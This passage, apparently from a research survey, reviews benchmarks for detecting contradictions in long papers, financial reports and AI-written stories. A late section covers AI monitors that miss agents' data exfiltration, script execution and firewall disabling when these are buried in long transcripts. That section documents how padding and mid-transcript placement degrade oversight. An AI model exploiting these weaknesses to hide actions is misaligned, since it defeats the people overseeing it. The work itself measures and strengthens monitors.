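In the experiments above, the question specified what to look for. In other tests, the reader gets a whole document and has to say only whether anything in it is wrong, which is much closer to an audit. To score the answers, researchers need documents with known errors. Some researchers plant errors in sound documents, usually with a language model's help, and others collect documents in which people have already found errors. People wrote most of the documents, so the results may not apply to stories written by models.

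### Scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

ContraDoc (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) was an early test of this kind. It has 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 with none, so it can measure false positives as well as recall. The documents average 37.5 sentences, perhaps a page and a half, so the inconsistent sentence usually can't be far from the text it contradicts.

ContraDoc credits a reader with an evidence hit if the sentences it quotes include the inconsistent one. A reader could therefore get a perfect score by quoting the entire document, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They add two measures. If E is the set of sentences at fault and Ê is the set that the reader quotes, then

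$$\text{evidence precision} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|}, \qquad \text{evidence recall} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

Suppose the answer key for the bridge report lists both truck sentences, and a reader quotes the one on page 180 along with two harmless sentences. The reader's evidence precision is 1/3 and its evidence recall is 1/2. It gets no evidence hit, because a hit requires quoting every sentence in the key.

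A reader that wrongly calls a document consistent quotes nothing, so it scores zero on all three measures. The hit rate over all faulty documents is therefore the reader's ordinary recall multiplied by its hit rate on the documents it flags. For the transcript reader in the opening section, this is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

ContraDoc's answer key lists only one sentence per document, so a reader that quotes both sides of a contradiction, as an auditor would want, gets a precision of only 1/2. Tan, Zhang and colleagues built a second dataset, ContraDocPaired, with two sentences in each answer key.

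They also tested redact-and-retry on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. The model lists the inconsistent sentences, software deletes them from the document, and the model tries again until it finds nothing more. In a final call, the model decides which of the listed sentences to keep. On both datasets this produced better evidence overall than asking once, combining several answers or having the model criticise its own answer. No method was clearly best at the yes-or-no verdict, so a test that scored only verdicts would have missed the improvement. However, redact-and-retry can miss one sentence of a contradictory pair. If the model lists only one of the two truck sentences, deleting it also removes the conflict that would lead the model to list the other on a later attempt.

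### From an edit to a score

The benchmark for AI peer review in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) started with 257 papers from five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods support one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote a single paragraph to contradict one point on the map. Repeating this for different points produced 1,164 test papers, each with one planted contradiction.

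One of the papers describes Auto-PE, a way of telling a model where each part of its input is located. The original contains the equation

$$Y_i = \mathrm{Linear}(X_i) + \gamma P_i$$

X_i is the content of part i, and P_i is a list of numbers representing its position. The factor γ, which the model learns in training, controls how strongly position counts. GPT-4.1 removed it:

$$Y_i = \mathrm{Linear}(X_i) + P_i$$

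The edited equation looks normal on its own, since many models add positions without scaling them. It is wrong only because the paper's text still describes Auto-PE as scaling the position by a learned γ. This is the same kind of fault as the truck weights, although the published example doesn't show how many pages separate the equation from the description.

A reader could call the edited paper inconsistent for the wrong reason. Teo and colleagues had their reviewing system write an outline of the original paper, which still had γ in the equation. The outline described the paper's argument for using a single γ as logically inconsistent. When Teo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether this outline had caught the planted contradiction, it answered yes every time, apparently because both involved γ. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered no, on the grounds that the outline assumed γ was present. They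 chose o3 to judge the reviews in their main tests.

Suppose a reader makes the same complaint about the edited paper, and the answer key lists the equation and the description of γ. The reader would get full marks on a yes-or-no test because its verdict is right. But it quoted neither passage in the key, so its evidence precision, evidence recall and hit are all zero.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, but Scan*, combine the verdict, the evidence and the reasoning in a single score:

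$$S = S_{\text{detection}} \cdot \sqrt{S_{\text{location}} \cdot S_{\text{reasoning}}} \cdot P(n)$$

Detection is 1 if the reader names the target error and 0 otherwise, so the complaint about γ would again score zero. The reasoning score is the square of the share of the annotated reasoning steps that the reader completes in order. For the location of the evidence, the formula is

$$S_{\text{location}} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{2|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E| + |\hat{E}|} - 0.8\left(\frac{|\hat{E} \setminus E|}{|\hat{E}|}\right)^{2}\right\}$$

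The second term penalises evidence that isn't on the key. If a reader notices the missing γ but cites the equation and an irrelevant passage, its location score is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. With perfect reasoning, its total is √0.3, or about 0.55.

The last factor, P(n), lowers the score for each unrelated error the reader reports. It is 0.81 for two unrelated errors, 0.44 for three and less than 0.04 for five. A reader that explained the γ problem perfectly but also listed five other faults would score less than 4 out of 100, even if some of those faults were real.

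### How many planted errors readers find

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted 713 such errors by altering passages in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and automatic checks removed trivial edits. Each tested model then ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, placing the planted error in its top three passages 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 was second, with 16.3% and 35.2%.

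These figures imply many false leads. If GPT-5 lists ten passages for every paper, a person checking them all would read about 26 passages for each planted error found. With three passages per paper, the person would read about 16 for each error but find only half as many errors. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Gemini, also wrote the errors, which might have helped them recognise their own work. Xi and colleagues adjusted statistically for confounding factors, and GPT-5 still ranked first. Gemini ranked last.

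Li and colleagues set a broader task, with 1,800 questions about 715 papers in 13 natural sciences. For some questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors through coordinated edits to sentences in several sections or pages, so the reader had to combine evidence from different places. Other questions came from criticisms in public reviews of rejected papers, or concerned mistakes in how one paper described another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 30.3 out of 100, when it received the papers as plain text. It scored 15.6 when it received the pages as images. GPT-5 scored 22.5 on text and 19.2 on images. The scoring formula is strict, so a score of 30.3 doesn't mean that Gemini detected only 30% of the errors.

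The reasoning version of a large Qwen3 model scored 17.4, compared with 1.7 for the version that answers directly. Eight systems that retrieve selected passages for the model brought no significant improvement. This makes sense because a question that doesn't specify the fault gives these systems little to search for.

Teo and colleagues compared their system with three others on the peer-review benchmark. Their system uses Claude Sonnet 4 to outline a paper, reread it in detail and write a review. It produced four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if at least one review identified it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the o3 judge recognised only 86.8% of correct detections in a check of 50 reviews.

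One of the rival systems, LLM-Review, discards everything beyond 6,500 tokens, so it could not find a contradiction later in the paper. When Teo and colleagues switched it from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, they also gave it the full text, and it did much better. They credit the model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading the whole paper.

These systems were also writing ordinary reviews, and a reviewer may notice a problem but leave it out. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did better at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked specifically for errors than when asked for a review. An auditor should probably ask for errors directly.

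A user study gives a rough idea of how often the reviewing system built by Teo and colleagues, most of whom work at Sakana AI, raises false alarms. Researchers who submitted their own manuscripts agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated, or 68%. The share of valid complaints could be higher, because authors may reject fair criticism of their work.

### Longer financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes some texts much longer than a conference paper, which usually has a main text of about ten pages. Its benchmark has 973 mainly Chinese financial documents, averaging about 4,500 words, and a hard set of 24 documents of 32,000 to 120,000 words. The hard set averages 71,536 words and contains 83 errors.

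GPT-4o planted the errors, using examples that financial experts supplied. To create conflicts between distant passages, He and colleagues joined paragraphs such as the first and the last, and had GPT-4o edit the combined text. In one document, railway passenger numbers grew by 10.9% according to an early passage but by 5.7% according to a later table. GPT-4o filtered out unsuitable errors, and five experts then checked the rest, with three reviewing each error.

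A reader gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and assigns the right type of error. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, at 48.34%. On errors that required reasoning, such as conflicting clauses or figures, its recall was 57.35% and its precision 28.42%, so about seven in ten of its flags didn't count. Some had the right sentence but the wrong error type, while others were false alarms, such as a claim that 2025 was an impossible date. Two finance students who checked a sample of 100 documents found fewer of these errors, with a recall of 44.00%, but a much larger share of their flags counted, with a precision of 84.62%.

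Scores were much lower on the longest types of document. The best F1 was 59.68% on industry research reports, which are short, but 16.66% on company bylaws, 14.76% on listing prospectuses and 9.52% on bond prospectuses. Length may well be part of the reason, but prospectuses also differ from research reports in their language and in the kinds of error planted in them. Truncation may matter too, since the published settings give the Qwen models a context window of 32,768 tokens, which is probably too small for most documents in the hard set.

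He and colleagues also divided documents into beginning, middle and end, and concluded that errors in the middle were the hardest to find. Qwen3-14B scored 22.67%, 13.07% and 20.63% on the three parts. But the middle was clearly the worst part for only six of the nine models, and GPT-3.5 did best there. These results also concern an error's position in the document, which isn't the same as its distance from the passage it contradicts.

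Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence is limited. On a set of only 56 English documents, GPT-5 had an F1 of 53.38%, compared with 21.20% for GPT-4o-mini. Training on planted errors raised Qwen3-14B's F1 from 43.15% to 53.85%, but those errors were made in nearly the same way as the ones in the test. The model may have become better at finding errors in general, or only at recognising the kind that GPT-4o writes.

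### Planted errors compared with real ones

Testers who plant an error know which sentence changed, so they can score evidence as well as verdicts. They can also produce hundreds of items without paying experts to search for mistakes, and choose how serious each error is. Teo and colleagues measured seriousness by the number of steps on their map from the edited point to the nearest main claim. Every system found fewer contradictions as this number grew, which they take as a sign that the measure reflects seriousness.

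Another possible explanation is that some of the edited details don't conflict with anything else in the paper, so no reader could find them by checking for consistency. A main claim usually appears in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion, so an edit to one of these passages conflicts with the others. A detail such as the setting of an experiment may appear only once, and the procedure rewrites one paragraph without identifying another passage that the edit contradicts.

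Li and colleagues began with 3,500 candidate questions, some based on automatically planted errors and some on reviewers' criticisms. Their experts discarded 1,700 and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800. This suggests that a benchmark without expert review may contain many flawed items.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. In the peer-review benchmark, raters examined 50 contradictions and judged 34% of them incoherent with the adjacent sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. In one edited paper, the authors say their own method offers nothing new. A reader could flag that sentence without comparing it with the rest of the paper, so finding it is weak evidence that the reader can connect distant parts of a document.

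Teo and colleagues therefore also tested the systems on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, each with a comment explaining why. Every system did worse on these papers than on the planted contradictions. The Claude-based system reported a problem similar to the one in the comment for 26.07% of papers, and exactly the same problem for 16.11%. The best results from the other systems were 18.48% and 9.00%.

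Realism explains only part of this gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers. Some of the comments were also vague. One cited a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review that questioned the proof of that lemma didn't count as an exact match. The Claude-based system also normally limits its close reading to ten pages of main text. If that limit applied here, it would have missed errors later in the longer papers, which were up to 30 pages long.

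Planting errors in a document also leaves its natural errors in place, and nobody knows how many there are. Suppose a reader reports five faults, of which one is planted, two are genuine errors that the testers missed, and two are false alarms. The reader's real precision is 60%, but the testers would measure it as 20%. Xi and colleagues used accepted papers to reduce this problem, but peer reviewers don't catch every error.

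Errors reported by human reviewers are more realistic. In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of the papers submitted to a large AI conference in 2025. They searched 18,009 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers and confirmed 384 inconsistencies by hand. This method leaves out every error the reviewers missed, and auditors may need the most help with those.

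The reader in this test chooses the correct description of an inconsistency from four options, so guessing gives 25%. At first, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6% without seeing any of the paper, because the wording of the options gave the answer away. Rewriting the options in a uniform structured format reduced this to 34.0%. Selch and colleagues then gave models the same inconsistencies with different amounts of context:

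| Model | Relevant excerpts only | Full pages containing them | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |

Since the inconsistencies were the same in each column, harder errors can't explain the drop. Poorer image quality may explain part of it, because the whole paper was squeezed into five images with several pages in each. Like the needle tests, this one has something to find in every item, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

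PRISMM-Bench and the planted tests use different tasks and scoring, so their percentages can't show how much harder real errors are. The withdrawn papers are a more direct comparison because the same systems were tested on both kinds of error, but the differences in subject and length remain.

### Distance and length

None of these six studies separates the effect of the distance between two conflicting passages from the effect of document length. ContraDoc's documents are too short for this. He and colleagues planted conflicts between distant paragraphs but reported results by document type and by the error's position. The steps on Teo and colleagues' map measure how closely two ideas are related, so a claim on page 1 and its evidence on page 9 can be one step apart. Li and colleagues spread their edits over several pages, but their main results are grouped by type of error.

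PRISMM-Bench comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because it keeps the inconsistency fixed and changes the context. But when the model gets the whole paper instead of two excerpts, the text gets longer and the excerpts also move further apart. In 23.7% of the cases, both sides of the inconsistency are in the same figure, so adding the rest of the paper changes only the length. Comparing these cases with conflicts between separate pages would help distinguish the effect of length from the effect of distance.

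Testers could use the bridge report to separate the effects of distance and length more cleanly. In one experiment, they could keep the report at 183 pages and the "30-tonne" sentence on page 3, and place the "20 tonnes" sentence on page 4, 90 or 180. In a second, they could keep the two sentences one page apart and add or remove chapters elsewhere. If recall fell only in the first experiment, distance would be the problem, and an auditor could help by bringing related passages together. If it fell only in the second, length would be the problem, and giving the reader less text at a time would help more.

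## Contradictions in long texts written by models

Models also contradict themselves when testers do nothing to cause it, and researchers have measured this mainly in fiction. A model can write thousands of stories from short prompts, and a reader can find contradictions in a story without an outside source. For example, a character might have blue eyes in chapter 1 and green eyes in chapter 8.

### How ConStory-Bench counts errors

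*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The paper sorts errors into 19 types in five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and style. In one story, the label on a box of donated books gives the year as 1983. Twelve paragraphs later, a character recalls that her grandmother donated them in the late 1970s, when the character was in middle school.

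The checker is OpenAI's o4-mini with separate instructions for each group. It extracts passages that seem likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and the reason. Extracting first keeps the number of comparisons small, since 40 passages form only 780 pairs. But the checker misses a contradiction if it doesn't extract one of the conflicting passages, as might happen with "20 tonnes" in the bridge report.

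The main measure is consistency error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. For a story with e errors and w words, it is

$$\mathrm{CED} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

Error density is the number of errors per 10,000 words, so a 9,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.2. A model's score is the average density of its stories. Very short stories can affect this score a lot, because one error in 800 words gives a density of 12.5. GPT-5 had the lowest score, 0.113, averaging 0.09 errors per story in stories of about 9,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the worst model, LongAlign-13B, scored 3.664.

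Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that errors grow roughly linearly with length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also varied in how much they wrote for each prompt, so some of the longer stories may have more errors because their plots are more complicated.

### How well the checker agrees with people

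Li, Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 200 generated stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, a recall of 55.0%. Its precision was 88.4%, or higher if it also found some errors that models had made on their own. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the checker about errors of that kind.

Two professional web novelists did much worse on the same stories, with an average recall of 13.9% in the paper's table and 17.1% in its text. However, they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which is about six minutes per story if they worked ten hours a day. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what careful human readers would find.

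### How far a contradiction is from the fact

Li, Guo and colleagues also measured the distance between the passage that establishes a fact and the one that contradicts it, as a share of the story's length. The last column gives the average distances in words for a 9,000-word story.

| Type of error | Average gap | Words in a 9,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,790 |
| Dates, seasons and other absolute times | 29.7% | 2,670 |
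| What a character remembers | 25.4% | 2,290 |
| Numbers | 23.8% | 2,140 |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4% | 2,110 |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% | 420 |

Shifts of perspective, such as from "I" to "he", are mostly local, so a reader could catch them by reading one page at a time. For contradictions about geography and time, the gap between the conflicting statements is close to 33% of the text's length, the average distance between two randomly chosen places. Even so, 2,790 words is only about 4,000 tokens, far less than the 124,000 tokens between the two truck weights.

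The reported contradictions also come surprisingly early. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the later one would be 67% of the way through the text on average, but for every type in the table except perspective, the contradicting passage averaged between 34% and 49%. The models may have contradicted themselves less towards the end, or the checker may have listed early errors and missed later ones. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations because they cover only the contradictions the checker found.

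An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can also use them to decide where to look for errors. In two Qwen models, entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, averaged 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text. These averages don't show how many errors an auditor would catch by checking only the high-entropy passages.

### Longer stories that look cleaner

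*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) extended the benchmark to stories of up to 100,000 words. At first, Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge whole stories that an AI agent had written from 20 prompts. They counted both individual contradictions and how many of the 19 types occurred.

| Story length in words | Contradictions reported | Per 10,000 words | Error types reported | Per 10,000 words |
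|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

The stories became five times as long, but the judge reported only 2.5 times as many contradictions. The density of error types fell by about 40% at each step. Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because a second error of the same type isn't counted. But the density of individual contradictions, which includes repeated errors, also fell by 26% and then 31%.

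Wan and Chen attribute the drop to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text. The effect is easiest to see with a fixed ceiling. Suppose a model makes four contradictions per 10,000 words at every length, and a judge never lists more than ten:

| Words | Real contradictions | Listed | Measured density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 10 | 1 |

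The writing is equally inconsistent throughout, but the longest text appears to have a quarter as many contradictions per word as the shortest. The ceiling also hides differences between writers. A model that made eight contradictions per 10,000 words would also score 1 at 100,000 words, because the judge would miss 70 of its 80 contradictions. The real judge had a softer limit, since its count kept rising, but the bias is in the same direction.

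### Judging only the end

To correct for this, Wan and Chen have the judge list errors in about the same amount of text, however long the story is. They insert a marker roughly 10,000 words before the end. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. They then divide the number of reported contradictions by the number of words after the marker.

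In the bridge report, 10,000 words take up about 20 pages, so the marker would go near page 163. The judge should report the contradiction in the truck weights because "20 tonnes" is on page 180, after the marker, and it can use page 3 as evidence. It should ignore a conflict between pages 3 and 90, since both come before the marker.

Wan and Chen used this method to compare two ways of helping a model remember what it has written. In one, the model rewrites a summary after each chapter and sees only that summary of the earlier text. In the other, it keeps structured notes on characters, events and unresolved plot threads, and can look up earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

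| Writer and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.70 | 7.22 |

The figures no longer decline steadily with length. The rise from 10,000 to 20,000 words may be partly an effect of the method, because at 10,000 words the judge covers the whole story, including early chapters that have little before them to contradict. Abandoned plot threads also inflate the figures for long stories, because the judge looks for them in the whole story but Wan and Chen divide by only the words after the marker. Excluding these threads doesn't restore the decline seen with whole-story judging.

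At 100,000 words, the DeepSeek stories written with notes have a density of 7.24, about eight times the 0.91 from whole-story judging. The comparison is rough because Wan and Chen changed the agent and the judge's instructions between the two measurements, and because the end of a story has more earlier text to conflict with than the middle does. But a gap this large suggests that the whole-story judge left most contradictions unlisted.

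A summary can create a contradiction between distant chapters. In one 100,000-word story, a doctor says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as approximately 1963, and in chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. An auditor who read only that summary and the final chapters would find them consistent. Structured notes can preserve mistakes too. In another story, the model changed a bishop's name in a later chapter, recorded the new name in its notes and kept using it.

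Wan and Chen also tested whether the judge could connect passages that were far apart. They planted 120 explicit contradictions, with the later statement always after the marker and the earlier one up to about 101,000 words before it. The judge reported all 120, so distance alone didn't stop it from finding obvious conflicts. A weaker judge's recall had fallen from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. Subtle contradictions could still be harder for the stronger judge to find when the statements are far apart. The stronger judge also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 6 of 24 control pairs whose statements agreed.

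Judging only the end of a text samples its consistency, but an auditor usually has to check the whole text. If the marker moved through a 100,000-word text in ten equal steps, and the judge read all the earlier text each time, the judge would read 550,000 words in total. A separate reading for each of the five groups of errors would raise that to 2.75 million, which is a reason to consider other ways of dividing a text.

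### Why the densities differ tenfold

The better models in ConStory-Bench score between 0.1 and 0.7, while every density in Wan and Chen's main results is above 4.5. The two studies have no writer model in common, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the original protocol in *ConWriter*, with o4-mini as the judge. The table compares their results with Wan and Chen's for the same model without added memory.

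| Study | Prompts | Judge | What the study counts | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 12,000 words | All four kinds, 20 stories | o4-mini | Original protocol | 0.66 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues, 12,000 words | Minimal plot only, 5 stories | o4-mini | Original protocol | 1.32 |
| Wan and Chen, 10,000 words | Minimal plot only | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Error types | 6.23 |
| Wan and Chen, 10,000 words | Minimal plot only | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Every contradiction | 9.29 |

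Differences between writer models can't explain this gap. The choice of prompts explains some of it, because models make more errors when the prompt gives only a minimal plot. Here the density doubles, though the second row has only five stories. In the much larger samples of Li, Guo and colleagues, the density for such prompts was 29% higher than the overall density for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% higher for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

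The counting rule accounts for another factor of 1.5. The formula in *Lost in Stories* refers to errors, but Wan and Chen state that the released code counts error types. If they are right, the second and third rows are the fairest comparison, and they still differ by a factor of almost five.

The judge and its instructions probably explain most of what remains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may find real errors that o4-mini misses, but it also filed each planted contradiction under about four types on average, which inflates the count under either method. The wording of the instructions can also matter a great deal. In 20 stories of 10,000 words, the number of reported errors nearly tripled when Wan and Chen put the marker before the first chapter instead of leaving it out. But even with no marker in the story, the judge was told to report only errors that came after it, so the baseline wasn't the original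 instructions. Neither study gave the same stories to both judges, so the effect of the judge can't be separated from that of the wording.

A company could use either method to compare two writer models, as long as it kept the judge, instructions, prompts and counting rule the same. It couldn't use these densities to estimate how many contradictions a typical AI-written report contains.

### From stories to reports and code

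Many of the errors in stories can also occur in reports: about half of the contradictions in the last row of the table above concern names, numbers, descriptions, dates, durations, simultaneous events or places. These studies tested only fiction, but the undercounting in long texts is likely to affect reports too, since it seems to come from having to list many errors at once. Undercounting should matter less when an auditor only needs to know whether a text contains at least one serious fault.

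Stories also contain apparent contradictions that aren't errors. A character can lie or misremember, and a twist can overturn what the reader believed. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions from mistakes. Reports should have fewer such contradictions, but their writers often draw on outside sources that disagree. A report's statements can also be consistent with each other and still be false. A report that gave the truck's weight as 30 tonnes throughout would pass a consistency check even if the truck weighed 20.

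The results apply less well to code. A variable can hold 5 on line 10 and 7 on line 900 without error, and a compiler or a test run will expose many real conflicts between distant files. The closest equivalent to a contradiction in a story is probably a conflict that doesn't stop the program from running, such as when one module records a weight in tonnes and another reads it as kilograms.

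## Tests on long agent transcripts

Checking an agent's transcript should be easier than an open-ended search for contradictions, because the auditor usually has a list of forbidden actions and a single line can be enough to show one. Leading models from early 2026 catch most such actions in short transcripts, but they miss far more in transcripts as long as those coding agents now produce.

### Known bad actions in long coding sessions

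In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested models as monitors, which read transcripts to look for dangerous actions. They point out that earlier tests rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

The test items were of two kinds. The more obvious kind was a clean transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a harmful command added to one of the agent's own commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. The subtler kind was a transcript of an agent disabling a firewall, taken from an existing test called MonitorBench and padded with clean Claude Code transcripts.

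The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt listed the kinds of harmful behaviour to flag, described legitimate activity not to flag, and asked for a true-or-false verdict. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the subtler actions, the models missed them 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. The obvious actions were also much harder to detect in long transcripts, and none of the three models caught them all.

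The multiples depend heavily on a model's miss rate in short transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a 30-fold increase is possible only for a model that missed at most 3.3% of the actions in short transcripts. A monitor whose miss rate rose from 2% to 40% would have a multiple of 20, and one whose miss rate rose from 30% to 60% would have a multiple of 2, but the first would miss fewer actions at both lengths. Martin and Roger didn't measure the false positive rates precisely, so they consider comparisons of one model at different lengths more reliable than comparisons between models.

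A monitor can recognise these actions without connecting distant passages, so the distance between two conflicting statements can't explain the misses. The amount of surrounding text seems to be enough to cause them. However, several sessions joined together are less coherent than one long run. Models did better in Chroma's needle tests when the surrounding text was shuffled, so a real run of the same length could be even harder to monitor.

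### Position in the transcript

Models still do worse on the middle of a long input when monitoring, though no longer in simple retrieval. When Martin and Roger placed an obvious action at different points in a transcript, detection was worst in the middle, especially without extended reasoning.

Padding on both sides of the MonitorBench transcript sharply reduced detection of the subtler actions. With 500,000 tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning detected only 5% of them. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

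In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them bad, a monitor with 5% recall would catch one. If it also flagged 2% of the 980 clean transcripts, it would raise about 20 false alarms. A flagged transcript would then have about a 5% chance of being bad, compared with 2% for a transcript picked at random.

### What helped the monitors

More reasoning usually improved recall. The exceptions were Opus 4.6, which didn't use the larger reasoning budget it was given, and GPT-5.4, whose recall didn't improve with a larger budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench transcript.

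Reading the transcript repeatedly during the run also helped. The monitor reads everything up to a certain action, gives a verdict, and repeats this at later actions. More frequent readings give it more chances to judge a bad action while that action is still recent.

The cost rises quickly if the monitor rereads the transcript from the beginning each time. Ten evenly spaced readings of an 800,000-token transcript would cover 80,000 tokens, then 160,000, and so on, for a total of 4.4 million. At the flat rate of $5 per million given earlier for Opus 4.6, that would cost $22, compared with $4 for reading each token once. Repeated readings can also produce more false alarms. If each reading had an independent 2% chance of flagging a clean transcript, ten readings would flag about 18% of clean transcripts. Readings of the same text are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure should be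 lower, but a company would need to measure the false positive rate of the whole procedure.

Martin and Roger also tried inserting a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. They had noticed that models could identify the obvious actions if the transcript ended right after them. The reminders helped with these actions, but not with the subtler ones when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

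Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, gave mixed results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens containing one-line bad actions. The model became much better at finding very similar actions, but its improvement on the padded MonitorBench transcripts wasn't statistically significant. Training on artificial business records, such as a log of spending approvals with a policy to check it against, helped it slightly with the obvious actions but made it worse on MonitorBench. Martin and Roger concluded that neither kind of data is good enough to train a monitor.

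All the bad actions in these tests take up a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger think misconduct spread over many steps could be even harder to detect. It would be more like the rounding fault in the bridge report.

### Newer models and other tasks

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the leading models from the second half of 2026. Those models may well do better, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the longest MRCR inputs. But Opus 4.6 also did fairly well on MRCR and still missed more bad actions in long transcripts.

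A small code-auditing experiment in *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) also found that performance fell as context grew, though the contexts were much shorter. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.4-mini, passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000 (roughly 75,000 tokens). The result was the same whether the added text was relevant or irrelevant. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and performance did not fall on a second task. With a detailed checklist supplied from outside, 10 of 10 runs passed, compared with 5 of 10 with a general instruction to self-check.

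Length can also make monitors too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) measures how much higher a monitor's average suspicion score is for malicious runs than for harmless ones. In artificially lengthened runs of a bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave the harmless runs higher average scores beyond 30,000 tokens. Adding a separate stage to extract facts, which is one way of reading in parts, increased this difference again.

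A monitor might keep a high recall only because it flags almost everything. A monitor whose recall falls may only be flagging less readily, and lowering its threshold would then recover some of the lost recall. Telling these cases apart requires running the same monitor on a version of the same transcript with nothing wrong in it.

### Why each faulty run needs a clean twin

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test that matches every faulty run with a clean one. In the clean runs, a script correctly handles requests at a simulated customer-support desk, for example by checking whether an order qualifies for a refund before paying it. Another program then changes one step and replays the run to produce the faulty version. The test includes 50 runs for each of six types of fault, plus 100 clean runs.

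In four of the six fault types, the agent's final reply is the same as in the matching transcript without the fault. For instance, an agent that skips the required eligibility check before a refund can send the customer the same message as one that does the check. Mohammadi gave Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, only the request and the reply. Its recall on these four types ranged from 34% to 76%, but it can't have detected any of the faults, because its input was identical for the faulty and clean versions. It was flagging replies based on their content, including 13 of 17 clean replies about full-price refunds.

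Subtracting the flags on the clean twins removes this effect. Mohammadi calls the result paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)$$

Here N is the number of pairs, f is 1 if the judge flags the faulty run and 0 if it doesn't, and c is defined the same way for the clean twin. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags faulty and clean runs equally often scores 0.

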